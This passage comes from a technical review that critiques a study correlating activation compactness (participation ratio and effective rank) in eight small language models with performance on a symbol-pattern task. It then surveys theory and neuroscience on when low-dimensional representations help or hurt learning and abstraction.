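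Five of the models are Qwen models from Alibaba, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two are LLaMA models from Meta, with 3 and 8 billion, and the last is Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. All eight date from 2024 or earlier and are small by the standards of late 2026.

### How the models got their PR and ER

The texts were 100 prompts from Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of instructions. Each model processed prefixes of every prompt at several lengths, from 20 to 150 tokens. At each length, Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the tokens' activations from the last layer, centred them and computed normalised PR and ER. A model's final value for each measure is the highest across the prefix lengths.

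Using the last layer avoids most of the trouble with massive activations, since late blocks usually cancel them. But it is a less obvious place to look for an abstract rule, because the model converts the last layer's activations straight into a prediction of the next token. Their spread therefore depends partly on how varied the coming tokens are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues divide a transformer's processing into mixing, compression and refinement, and they assign roughly the last 15% of layers to refinement for the specific task.

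The study measured PR and ER on ordinary English instructions from Alpaca but tested abstraction with strings of letters. The correlations therefore concern how compactly each model represents everyday text, not the letter strings it has to continue. A model's activations could be diffuse on Alpaca and compact on letter strings.

Qwen-14B, Qwen-3B and Qwen-7B were among the most compact models by PR, LLaMA-3B and Qwen-0.5B were diffuse, and Mistral-7B was in between. Model size explains only part of this variation. The correlation with log parameter count was −0.51 for PR and −0.41 for ER, compared with −0.85 for the uncertainty floor. Models with similar test scores could also have quite different profiles. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B did about equally well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B had much lower PR and ER.

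### The symbol task and its scoring

The test of abstraction is Symbolic Pattern Completion (SPC), a set of 100 sequences that a program generates from five types of rule, including alternation (ABAB), mirroring (ABBA) and progression (ABCD). After ten solved examples, the model must give exactly the next three symbols of a sequence. For example, the correct answer for DYDYDYDYDYDY is DYD.

Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish surface-driven answers (repeated or copied symbols) from rule-driven ones, but their correlations use only each model's average score. That score is a character-level F1, which combines the fraction of the model's symbols that belong to the right answer with the fraction of the right answer that the model produced. It does not depend on the order of the symbols, so it separates the two kinds of answer poorly. For the DYD item, the scores are as follows:

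| Answer | How a model could arrive at it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DYD | Inferring the alternation, or copying the first three symbols | 1.00 |
| DDY | Right letters in the wrong order | 1.00 |
| YDY | Copying the last three symbols | 0.67 |
| YYY | Repeating the last symbol | 0.33 |

A model that wrote three random letters, each equally likely to be D or Y, would average 0.75 on this item. It would need only the identity of the two symbols, not their arrangement, and the task should make such surface information useless.

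The first row of the table is a problem even for a score that respects order. A model can continue an alternating sequence perfectly by finding an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copying whatever followed it, a strategy that transformers readily learn. The same is true of any rule that repeats a block. To separate copying from inference, a sequence has to make them disagree. In ABCBCDCDE, for example, each group of three starts one letter later than the group before, so the rule gives DEF while copying the last group gives CDE. (Under the F1 score, CDE would still earn 0.67.)

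Answer length may affect the scores too. Unless the scoring program trims long answers, a model that continues the alternation correctly but writes DYDYDY instead of DYD would also get 0.67, because half of its symbols are surplus. Part of the difference between two models' scores could then come from how well they follow the instruction to write three symbols.

Another weakness is that Chakraborty and colleagues drew the ten solved examples from the same file as the test items. Unless the program excludes the item under test, about ten of the 100 items have their own answer in the prompt. If the five rules are equally common, around nine prompts in ten contain at least one solved example of the same rule as the test item. All eight models had this help, but it rewards skill at finding and copying an earlier example. Scores generally improved when the prompt included examples, but they didn't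 rise steadily with the number of examples.

A high SPC score is therefore reasonable evidence that a model can continue simple patterns, but weak evidence of abstraction in the sense of applying a rule to a new surface form, because the task never presents a rule in one set of symbols and tests it in another.

### The correlations

Models with more compact activations did better on SPC. The table gives the main results with the published p-values. A p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the two quantities were unrelated.

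| Task and measure | Correlation | p | Rank correlation after controlling for size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPC and PR | −0.79 | 0.02 | −0.90 (p = 0.003) |
| SPC and ER | −0.71 | 0.047 | −0.82 (p = 0.013) |
| Dyck-languages and ER | −0.69 (rank) | 0.058 | −0.55 (p = 0.16) |

The most obvious alternative explanation is that larger models are both more compact and more capable, so the last column controls for parameter count. A rank correlation compares the order of the models on two measures, and the partial version removes the part of each ordering that parameter count predicts. The relationship remained strong for SPC. The p-values in that column are slightly too small, because they match a calculation with six degrees of freedom, but controlling for one variable among eight models leaves five. The corrected values for SPC are about 0.006 for PR and 0.024 for ER, both still below the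 usual threshold of 0.05.

Chakraborty and colleagues recognised that they had designed SPC around the behaviour they expected PR and ER to reflect, so the agreement "could be self-fulfilling". They therefore also used a task made by others, Dyck-languages from BIG-Bench Hard, in which the model has to close an unfinished string of brackets. After `[ ( { }` the answer is `) ]`, because the most recently opened bracket has to close first. Copying from earlier in the string doesn't produce this answer, so the task tests rule-following better than an alternating sequence does.

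On 120 of these items, with five solved examples in each prompt, models with lower ER again did better, but the result fell just short of significance and weakened when Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for size. They concluded that they could not separate it from a general effect of scale. The scoring may also have obscured the relationship. They correlated ER with a word-level F1, which in its usual form ignores order, as the character-level F1 does. It would give full marks to the wrongly ordered `] )`, although ordering the brackets is the whole difficulty of the task.

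So the relationship is clearest on SPC, the task that the relationship's proposers built, and weaker on the outside task that comes closest to testing the same ability. This could be because SPC scores partly reflect something peculiar to SPC, or because the relationship is real but moderate and was measured on eight models.

Results on three public benchmarks raise a separate question of whether compactness is linked to abstraction in particular. Chakraborty and colleagues correlated all three of their measures with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, MMLU-Pro (more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and IFEval (about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check). All nine correlations were negative, ranging from −0.32 to −0.75, but only the one between entropy and BIG-Bench Hard was significant.

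With eight models, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.707 to reach p < 0.05. The correlation between ER and SPC, at −0.71, barely meets that threshold, and several benchmark correlations barely miss it. Seven of the nine benchmark correlations lie between −0.65 and −0.75. At most three of those seven involve entropy, so at least four involve PR or ER and are nearly as strong as the correlation between ER and SPC. These results don't show that compact models are better at inferring rules specifically, rather than somewhat better at most things. The control for model size might distinguish these two explanations if the SPC correlations remained and the benchmark correlations disappeared.

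### Eight models from three families

A correlation of −0.79 means that PR accounts for 62% of the variance in SPC scores among these eight models. The strength of the relationship in other models is much less certain. Fisher's transformation, the standard method, gives a 95% interval of about −0.19 to −0.96, assuming that the models are independent draws from a larger population. Over that range, PR would account for between 4% and 92% of the variance. For ER the interval is about −0.01 to −0.94.

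The p-values are also not corrected for the number of correlations in the study. There are six, because the study compares three measures with scores on two tasks, SPC and Ambiguous Reasoning. In the second task, a model uses a hint to choose between two meanings of a phrase. Multiplying each p-value by six, the simplest correction, raises the SPC results to 0.12 for PR and 0.28 for ER. This may be too harsh, since Chakraborty and colleagues expected in advance that SPC would correlate with PR and ER, and correcting for just those two correlations gives 0.04 for PR. The corrected partial correlation with PR would remain significant even after the sixfold correction. The evidence is therefore suggestive, and the partial correlation is the firmest part of it.

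A more serious problem is that the models aren't independent. Five of the eight are Qwen models, with closely related designs and training. If something about Qwen's training makes a model both compact and good at patterns, those five are closer to one observation than five. There is some reason to suspect this, because three of the Qwen models are at the compact end.

Training that improves mathematics and code is a plausible candidate for such a common cause, since it might well also improve the continuation of symbol sequences. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the 7B model outperformed similar-sized competitors, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on many benchmarks, and scored 49.8 on a test of difficult mathematics and 57.9 on a coding test. Whether such training also lowers PR on English instructions is unknown, but a comparison of eight finished models cannot rule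 it out.

Controlling for parameter count does not remove differences of this kind. In the same report, the 0.5B Qwen model outperforms Google's Gemma2-2.6B, which is about five times its size, on various mathematics and coding tasks, so parameter count is a poor proxy for training. It is also an imperfect guide to architecture, since the 3B Qwen model has 36 layers and the 7B model has only 28, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

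Comparing only the Qwen models would reduce differences in training recipe. But there are only five, so a correlation would have to be stronger than ±0.88 to be statistically significant, and the largest model is almost 30 times the size of the smallest. A better sample would include many families, several of them with more than one model of about the same size.

### Dividing by width

Normalising PR by layer width could create a link between compactness and ability where none exists, because it makes wider layers look more compact and larger models are usually wider. The next table shows the effect on a PR of 20. The widths for models up to 7B come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. The 14B width comes from the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which covers coding models with the same architecture as Qwen2.5.

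| Model | Width | Normalised value of a PR of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-0.5B | 896 | 0.022 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.013 |
| Qwen-3B | 2,048 | 0.010 |
| Qwen-7B | 3,584 | 0.006 |
| Qwen-14B | 5,120 | 0.004 |

The largest model would appear more than five times as compact as the smallest. If larger models also score better on SPC, the division alone produces a negative correlation.

The divisor also depends on the number of tokens. At a prefix length of 20, the 100 prompts supply at most 2,000 tokens, so the divisor for Qwen-14B is no more than 2,000, but it rises to 5,120 once there are at least that many tokens. If the model's ER stayed at 100 as the prefix grew, its normalised value would fall from 0.05 to about 0.02. For Qwen-0.5B, the divisor would be 896 throughout. Since the final value is the maximum over prefix lengths, a wide model's value may come from a short prefix and a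 narrow model's from a long one.

Two of the study's results suggest that width is not the whole explanation. The first is the partial correlation, which controls for parameter count. Ranking the eight models by parameter count gives almost the same order as ranking them by width (the rank correlation is 0.96), so this control also removes most of what width could contribute to the ranking.

The other result comes from Chakraborty and colleagues' check on outlier units, which used a random sample of 2,048 tokens and a single prefix length of 100. Six of the eight models have at least 2,048 units, so their raw PR and ER were divided by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged. The other two, the smallest Qwen models, had smaller divisors, which made them look more diffuse than they should. The rank correlations with SPC were −0.76 for ER (p = 0.028) and −0.69 for PR (p = 0.058).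 The relationship therefore holds when most of the models are normalised equally, though for PR it narrowly misses statistical significance. Publishing the raw PR and ER for each model would settle whether the relationship depends on the normalisation.

In a small sample, one extreme model may produce most of an ordinary correlation. Rank correlations give an extreme value no extra weight, and the two here are nearly as strong as the ordinary ones.

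### How stable the measurements are

Chakraborty and colleagues varied most of the choices that could change a model's PR or ER. The measurements were fairly robust to these changes, with some exceptions that matter for the proposal.

The study repeated the measurements with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 prompts. For every measure, the ranking of the models at 100 prompts had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the ranking at 1,000. At 10 prompts, the correlation was only 0.05 for PR and 0.57 for ER. So 100 prompts are enough to rank these eight models, but 10 are far too few. The bias from small samples can still distort the values themselves, which matters if a researcher wants to know how much more compact one model is than another.

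They also replaced Alpaca with Dolly, another set of instructions, and with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. ER ranked the models more consistently, with correlations of 0.88 to 1.00 between its rankings on any two of the three datasets, compared with 0.67 to 0.86 for PR. PR therefore has the stronger link to SPC, but its ranking depends more on the choice of text. For example, LLaMA-3B had the highest PR on Dolly and WikiText, but not on Alpaca. Repeating the SPC correlation with PR from the other two datasets would show how much of the −0.79 depends on Alpaca.

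The most variable unit held about 9% of a model's total variance on average, and the top five held about 19%. To test the effect of these outliers, Chakraborty and colleagues clipped the activations of those five units to within three standard deviations of their means and recomputed PR and ER. The order of the models did not change on either measure, which is good evidence that a few extreme units do not produce the ranking in the last layer.

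The choice of summary mattered more. Using the mean or median over prefix lengths instead of the maximum gave nearly the same rankings for PR and ER (correlations of 0.95 to 0.98). With the minimum, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.64 for PR and −0.31 for ER. Among eight models, −0.31 is closer to no relationship than to the reversal that Chakraborty and colleagues describe. A claim such as "Qwen-14B is more compact than LLaMA-3B" is therefore about typical or maximum values over a range of prefix lengths. The minimum could rank the models differently, and the proposal gives no reason to prefer one summary over another.

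These checks show that PR and ER are repeatable properties of a model, given a reasonable procedure, but not that either one affects how the model generalises. Correlations among trained models can't establish the claim by Chakraborty and colleagues that the compressibility and redundancy of activations "directly impact a model's generalization".

### The middle layers

The study's measurements at other depths show that the comparison has a narrow basis. In the middle layers of all eight models, normalised PR and ER are at their lowest possible value, 1/K, which means that nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. In the Qwen models, the values start high, fall to this minimum and rise again in the last layers, a shape that Chakraborty and colleagues call an hourglass. In the LLaMA and Mistral models, they are low from the first layers and rise only near the end.

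Massive activations are a likely reason for the floor. This is an inference, because Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues demonstrated the effect on uncentred activations from single texts, whereas these measurements use centred activations pooled over the tokens of many texts.

Whatever its cause, the floor makes the middle layers useless for comparing these models, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge. It also limits the proposal, because all eight models are as compact as the measure allows in their middle layers but differ in how well they continue patterns. If compactness matters for abstraction, it must be compactness at the last layer or a kind that PR and ER did not detect in the middle layers. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurements with massive tokens removed could distinguish between these two possibilities.

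### Choosing and monitoring models

Chakraborty and colleagues propose two practical uses for the profiles. One is model selection, where a developer who needs a model for symbolic or algorithmic patterns might prefer one with a low PR. The correlations across the eight models give this some support, but running a candidate on a sample of the actual task takes only slightly more effort and measures its performance directly. The SPC test itself has only 100 short items. A profile would be more useful where no such sample exists, but the developer would then have to assume that the relationship holds for a new model and a new task, where there is the least evidence for it.

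The other use is monitoring, where an operator would track PR and ER while a model is in service and treat a sudden rise as a warning of adversarial inputs or of material unlike the training data. This doesn't depend on the link with abstraction, because it compares a model's PR and ER only with their own past values. It needs a stable baseline, though, and the study's figures suggest that a baseline would be hard to set. PR differed by up to a factor of three between Alpaca, Dolly and WikiText, which are all ordinary English text. A threshold suited to one kind of text could raise false alarms or miss real changes on another, unless the operator first measured how PR varies across the model's normal work.

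They also suggest penalising very high PR during training, which would directly test the causal claim if the rest of the training stayed the same.

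## Theory: when low dimensionality helps learning and when it hurts

Theorists have found that, in networks simple enough to analyse, low dimensionality helps learning in some cases and hurts it in others. A layer can separate more classes if the activations for each class occupy few dimensions, but a new class is easier to learn from a few examples if its activations spread across many dimensions.

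### Separating many classes

A layer's activations for pictures of dogs form a cloud of points, and its activations for pictures of cats form another. Neuroscientists call these clouds manifolds. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the layer's values and outputs yes or no depending on the sign. It divides the activation space with a flat surface, so it classifies every dog picture correctly only if the whole dog cloud lies on one side.

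*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) calculates how many classes a layer can hold before no linear readout can label them all correctly. It assigns a random yes or no label to each of P classes in a layer of N units. When P and N are both large, the chance that some linear readout labels every class correctly drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a critical ratio α = P/N, called the manifold capacity.

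Capacity is highest, at α = 2, when each class is a single point. At the other extreme, each class fills an unbounded flat region of D dimensions. A readout gives the same answer throughout such a region only if its weights are perpendicular to all D directions, since otherwise moving far enough along one of them would flip the sign. P classes therefore rule out PD of the N dimensions, leaving N − PD to separate P points. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives α = P/N = 1/(D + ½), or about one class for every 20 units when D is 20.

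Real clouds are between these extremes. For clouds that are neither very small nor very low-dimensional, Chung and colleagues derived the approximation

α ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

where D is the dimension of each class's cloud and R is its radius, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Shrinking either one raises capacity.

D and R here describe a cloud's "anchor point". Each cloud has at most one, which helps hold the separating surface in place and moves as the labels and the other classes change. R is the anchor point's typical distance from the cloud's centre, and D measures how many directions it moves in. For small ellipsoidal clouds, D equals the PR of the class's own covariance spectrum, but for larger clouds it can be much higher. Chung and colleagues gave the example of a cloud with ten long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long. Its PR is 14, and D is also about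 14 while the cloud is small, but D approaches 200 as the cloud grows because even the short axes of a large enough cloud can cross the separating surface.

In *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020) measured both quantities in AlexNet, an early image classifier. D fell from above 80 near the input to about 20 in the final feature layer, and R fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. The approximation gives 19 classes per 1,000 units for D = 80 and R = 1.4, and 128 for D = 20 and R = 0.8. The drop in dimension contributes a factor of 4 to the increase, and the drop in radius a factor of 1.7.

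The original theory assumes that the clouds have random positions and orientations. A later version adds measures of how the classes align. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that capacity falls when different classes vary along parallel directions. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) still found an effect of dimension in a check with two artificial classes in 1,000 units. Raising the dimension from 2 to 10 lowered capacity, as did raising the radius from 0.8 to 2.

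High capacity does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs, because the theory only concerns whether a separating surface exists, not whether a network would find it from a sample. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) use the margin, the distance between the separating surface and the nearest anchor points, as a proxy for test accuracy. For a fixed number of classes, compact clouds also allow a wider margin.

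### Learning a class from a few examples

*Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) studied a simple rule for learning new classes from the activations of a trained network. To distinguish coatis from numbats, the rule averages the activations for m pictures of each animal into a prototype, then assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer prototype. When tested with ResNet50, an image classifier, on 1,000 classes absent from its training, the rule chose correctly between two classes 92.0% of the time after one example of each and 98.6% after five.

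Their theory predicts the error on class a from a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

SNR = ½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(m·PR) + V_b/m + V_a)

This formula contains only the dominant terms. S is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by the squared radius of class a. R_a and R_b are the radii of the two classes, so the second term in the numerator is a bias against the larger class. V_a and V_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres. PR is the participation ratio of class a's cloud, and a higher PR means less noise and a lower error.

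PR matters because the rule compares distances. Each squared distance includes the dot product of two deviations: the new picture's from its class centre, and the prototype's from the true centre. These deviations are unrelated, so their dot product is noise. For two independent inputs of typical length 1, the squared dot product averages 1/PR, which also determines how far a small sample underestimates PR. Averaging m examples into the prototype divides that average by m.

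The table compares a PR of 12, which Sorscher and colleagues estimated for class clouds in macaque inferotemporal cortex (a high-level visual area), with a PR of 35, their estimate for class clouds in the trained network. Both columns use equal radii, S = 0.5 and V_a = V_b = 0.01, which are chosen for illustration.

| Examples per class | Error with PR 12 | Error with PR 35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21.8% | 12.8% |
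| 5 | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

With one example, the higher PR prevents nine errors per hundred. With 100 examples, the benefit almost disappears because averaging already removes most of the noise that a high PR would suppress. With unlimited examples, SNR depends only on S and V_a.

As Li and colleagues point out, this is the opposite of the capacity result, even though both concern the cloud of a single class. A ball of radius 1 shows how both can be true. A random point on its surface typically lies about 1/√D from the centre along any given direction, which is 0.5 in 4 dimensions and 0.1 in 100. A readout tested on random points therefore makes fewer errors as D rises. But the ball extends a full unit in every direction, and capacity requires the readout to classify every point correctly, including the farthest. Each added dimension is another direction in which the ball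 might cross the separating surface.

The few-shot theory predicted errors well for ResNet50 and for recordings from macaques. In this theory, a larger distance between the centres can compensate for a low PR. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that this distance explained the differences in accuracy between regions of human visual cortex, whereas dimensionality explained the differences in most layers of artificial networks.

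### Many tasks that share the same variables

The eight-model study computed PR over all inputs together instead of one class at a time. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) develops a theory for this case. In its model, each input comes from a few hidden variables, such as an object's size and position. Each task splits the possible values of these variables into two categories, and a linear readout learns the split from p labelled inputs.

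They proved that, under certain conditions, the average error over all such tasks depends on four quantities and falls when any one of them rises while the other three stay fixed:

- the PR of the activations
- the overall correlation between the units and the hidden variables
- the degree to which different variables occupy perpendicular directions with equal variance
- the degree to which noise stays out of those directions

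The influence of PR itself and of the overall correlation approaches zero as p grows, while that of the other two remains. So with plenty of data, it still matters whether the network keeps its variables separate from each other and from noise.

Wakhloo and colleagues also calculated the best possible representation for each amount of data. When examples are scarce, the variables that are less informative about the tasks have little variance in this representation, so its spectrum is steep and its PR is low. As the number of examples p grows, the variance of those variables increases and PR rises.

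Raising PR with the other quantities held fixed reduces error most when data are scarce, which is also when the best representation has the lowest PR. These results are compatible because a network can't usually raise PR alone. Spreading variance over uninformative variables also lowers the correlation with the hidden variables, and with few examples this increases error more than the extra dimensions reduce it.

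Of the results here, this one comes closest to supporting the proposal by Chakraborty and colleagues. It describes a case in which compact activations are best because the network has suppressed variables that its readout could not yet learn to use. It also predicts that this advantage disappears as the readout gets more examples to learn from, as distinct from the text used to train the underlying network. The theory approximates activations by a Gaussian cloud, but it also predicted errors accurately for small trained networks and for recordings from macaques.

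### Fitting noisy data without harm

A model with more parameters than examples can fit its training data perfectly, including errors in the labels. Large neural networks often do this and still predict well, although textbooks long taught that it leads to bad predictions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) showed that whether linear regression can also fit perfectly and predict well depends on the PR of the spectrum's tail.

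They considered n noisy examples and enough features for many perfect fits to exist, and chose the fit with the smallest coefficients. If the k largest eigenvalues of the feature covariance are set aside, the PR of the rest is

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

Up to constant factors, the noise in the labels adds

σ² (k*/n + n/R_k*)

to the prediction error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The cut-off k* is the smallest k at which the sum of the remaining eigenvalues is at least some constant multiple of n times the largest of them. For the harm to be small, k* has to be much smaller than n, and the tail's PR much larger.

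The first term is the usual error from estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The second arises because a perfect fit stores each label's error in the tail. A training example's stored error affects the prediction for a new input in proportion to the dot product between the tail parts of the two inputs. When this dot product is divided by the lengths of the tail parts, its average square is again 1/PR, where PR is now that of the tail. Adding up the effects of all n stored errors gives n/R.

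Bartlett and colleagues also require the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the largest, to be small compared with n. Otherwise the fit may distort the true relationship. A good spectrum therefore has a few large eigenvalues followed by many small, nearly equal ones.

The PR of the whole spectrum is almost no help in determining whether this condition holds. For example, with n = 1,000, two spectra could each start with ten eigenvalues of 1 and have a tail with a total variance of 10.

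| Tail | PR of the whole | ER of the whole | PR of the tail | Noise term, in units of σ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 eigenvalues of 0.005 | 39.8 | 283 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 eigenvalues of 0.0001 | 40.0 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.02 |

The noise does about 25 times as much harm in the first case. The overall PR is nearly the same in both cases, but the ER differs.

(Bartlett and colleagues call R_k an "effective rank", although it uses the PR formula. They give the same name to the sum of the tail eigenvalues divided by the largest of them. With no eigenvalues set aside, the latter is the usual "effective rank" in statistics, as *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) notes.)

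Few spectra make overfitting harmless when the number of features is infinite and the spectrum is fixed. If the k-th eigenvalue is 1/(k^α ln^β(k+1)), for example, overfitting becomes harmless as the number of examples grows only if α = 1 and β > 1. Spectra that make overfitting harmless are much easier to find in a finite space with far more dimensions than examples, where a small, equal amount of variance in every direction is enough.

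It is unclear how far the theorem carries over to deep networks. Very wide networks can behave almost like linear models with one feature per parameter, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that their assumption of independent components fails there, and they leave the extension as an open problem. The theorem also explains little about the PR of a language model's layer. A layer has a few thousand units and the model trains on vastly more tokens, so the tail's PR can't exceed the number of examples. The theorem is more relevant when a researcher trains a linear readout on 5,000 units with only 100 labelled texts.

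### Why deep networks favour low rank

The three theories of readouts and the regression theorem take a network's features as given. Other researchers have studied which features deep networks tend to learn. In *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021) proposed that deeper networks are biased towards solutions with lower effective rank, and they observed this bias both before and after training. They conjecture that the share of weight settings that produce a low effective rank grows with depth.

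If each layer passes on one direction twice as strongly as another, the factors multiply, so after ten layers the first is about a thousand times as strong as the second. The weaker direction is still present, so the ordinary rank is unchanged, but PR and ER approach 1.

The size of the weights provides a more exact argument. Many networks train with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Consider a network with L layers and no nonlinearities, which as a whole applies a single matrix with singular values s₁, s₂, and so on. The cheapest way to build this matrix is for each layer to contribute the L-th root of every singular value, at a total cost of

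L · Σ sᵢ^(2/L)

A matrix with one nonzero singular value of 2 and a matrix with four singular values of 1 both require a sum of squared weights of at least 4 in a one-layer linear network. With two layers the minimum sums are 4 and 8, and with ten they are about 11.5 and 40. In a network with L layers, each nonzero singular value σ adds σ^(2/L) per layer, which approaches 1 as L grows. The minimum sum per layer therefore approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank.

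Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, extended this to networks with ReLU-type nonlinearities, which compute piecewise linear functions. The bottleneck rank of such a function is the smallest k for which the function can be split into two steps with only k numbers passing between them. A deep network can compute the first step in its early layers, carry the k numbers unchanged through its middle layers and compute the second step at the end. In a very deep network, most of the cost comes from the middle layers, which contribute about k each. Jacot proved that, as depth grows, the minimum cost per layer approaches a value that is at least the Jacobian rank and at most the bottleneck rank. The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can respond to small changes in the input. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the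 bottleneck rank* (2025) derives similar limits for networks with residual connections, which transformers also use.

This bias toward low rank helps if the target function also has a low rank. If the right answer depends on a single combination of 100 input variables, a network that passes only one number through its middle layers has to ignore everything else, including accidental patterns in the training data.

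If the target has a higher rank, the bias towards low rank can do harm, because a nonlinear network can fit any finite training set with a rank of 1. It can project the inputs onto distinct points on a line and then assign the correct output to each point. Inputs that are neighbours on the line may have little else in common, so predictions between the training points can be badly wrong. The network has then memorised its data, even though the activations in the middle of the network are one-dimensional.

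Jacot showed that networks at the minimum of the training objective approach rank 1 if they are deep enough for the size of their dataset. In a network of depth L, fitting N points with a rank-1 function takes a squared parameter norm per layer of at most 1 + C_N/L, where C_N grows without limit as N increases if the true rank k is above 1. Fitting them with a function of the true rank takes at most k + C/L, where C does not depend on N. If these upper bounds were the actual norms, the rank-1 solution would have the smaller norm once L exceeded (C_N − C)/(k − 1). This threshold rises with more data, which widens the range of depths at which the network can recover the true rank.

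In theory, the best rank is the lowest one the target allows, and a still lower rank suggests a problem. The theory doesn't imply that every layer is low-dimensional. For example, a bottleneck can hold a single number that represents an angle, and a later layer can turn it into a hundred sines and cosines with a PR of 100.

Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025) found in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay also push weight matrices towards low rank, and that weight decay is essential to the effect. Huh and colleagues strengthened the bias towards low rank by adding linear layers, which don't enlarge the set of functions a network can compute, and the networks generalised better on the image datasets CIFAR and ImageNet. That suggests a low-rank bias suits natural images, though adding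 layers also changes how a network trains.

### Bounds on generalisation

A generalisation bound guarantees that a model's error on new data exceeds its training error by no more than some amount. A tight bound that depended on the spectrum of the activations would strongly support using PR or ER to predict generalisation. The recent bounds that involve rank are too loose to provide this support, and the tightest recent bounds for language models rely on compression instead.

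*Provable Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Nets* (2025) presents a bound that uses an effective rank in place of the parameter count. The proof treats a low effective rank as a restriction on the functions that a network can represent, which leaves less room for overfitting. The paper argues that the bound is consistent with the training curves of GPT and LLaMA models, because effective rank appears to grow as a power of dataset size. The bound then predicts that error falls as some power of dataset size, but does not specify the exponent. Many theories predict a power law, so this agreement does not show that effective rank is the right quantity or which of two models will do better.

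*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) bases its bounds on the approximate rank of the weight matrices instead of the activations. Its formulas show why bounds of this kind are usually loose. One has a leading constant of 288 and multiplies together the norms of successive layers, raised to a power that depends on how rank is measured. With 20 layers that each have a norm of 2, the product is about a million, which a typical exponent of ⅔ reduces to about 10,000. Multiplying by the constant gives about 3 million, before counting the widths and ranks of the layers. The number of training examples has to be well above this total before the bound guarantees anything. The product matters less and less as the weights become exactly low-rank, so the bound captures a real advantage of low rank, but it is too loose to help compare trained models.

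Researchers obtain tighter bounds for language models by compressing the model's parameters, on the principle that a model with a short description can't have memorised much of its training data (*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, 2026). *Requential Coding* (2026) reports the best bounds so far for language models with billions of parameters. Its method describes a model by efficiently encoding the data needed to train a close copy of it. PR doesn't measure description length, so a model could spread its activations over ten directions and still have memorised many facts.

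### Different clouds and different tasks

The results conflict only if they all refer to the same dimensionality, and they don't.

| Result | Cloud | Task | Favourable dimensionality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manifold capacity | One class | Separate as many classes as possible | Low |
| Few-shot learning | One class | Learn a new class from a few examples | High |
| Shared variables | All inputs | Learn many related tasks | High if all else is equal, but the best value is low when data are scarce |
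| Benign overfitting | Tail of the spectrum | Fit noisy labels exactly | Far above the number of examples |
| Low-rank bias | All inputs, at a bottleneck | Fit a function with small weights | As low as the target function allows |

The PR of a whole layer depends on both the spread within classes and the spread between them, so making every class more compact can raise or lower it. Suppose a layer represents 50 classes whose centres spread evenly over 49 directions, with a total variance of 1. Variation within the classes adds another variance of 1 in other directions. If this variation is confined to two directions, the layer's PR is 7.7. If it covers 200 directions evenly, the PR is 157. Removing it entirely shrinks each class to a point and maximises capacity. The PR is then 49 in both cases, which is an increase in the first and a decrease in the second.

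Chakraborty and colleagues pooled the tokens of 100 English prompts without dividing them into classes, so neither the capacity formula nor the few-shot formula predicts the sign of the correlation they found. To apply either formula to a language model, a researcher would first have to sort the activations into classes, for example by the rule that generated each symbol sequence, and then measure the PR of each class and the distances between the class centres.

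## Brain recordings: abstraction in low- and high-dimensional codes

Neuroscientists usually know the conditions at each moment of a recording, such as which picture the animal saw and which rule applied, so they can test without relying on PR or ER whether a group of neurons represents the rule abstractly. The results show that an abstract representation can have low or high dimensionality. In these studies, "high-dimensional" often means something other than a high PR.

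### Testing for an abstract format

*Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of an animal that sees red and blue triangles and circles. A researcher trains a linear decoder (another name for a linear readout) to tell triangles from circles using only the neural responses to red shapes, then tests it on the responses to blue ones. Its accuracy on the conditions left out of training is called the cross-condition generalisation performance. If it is high, the neurons represent shape in a way that carries over to a new colour.

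In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2020), Bernardi, Benna and colleagues call a variable abstract when this accuracy is significantly better than it would be if each condition's responses lay at a random location. An ordinary decoding test is easier to pass because the decoder trains on some trials from every condition and is tested on other trials from the same conditions.

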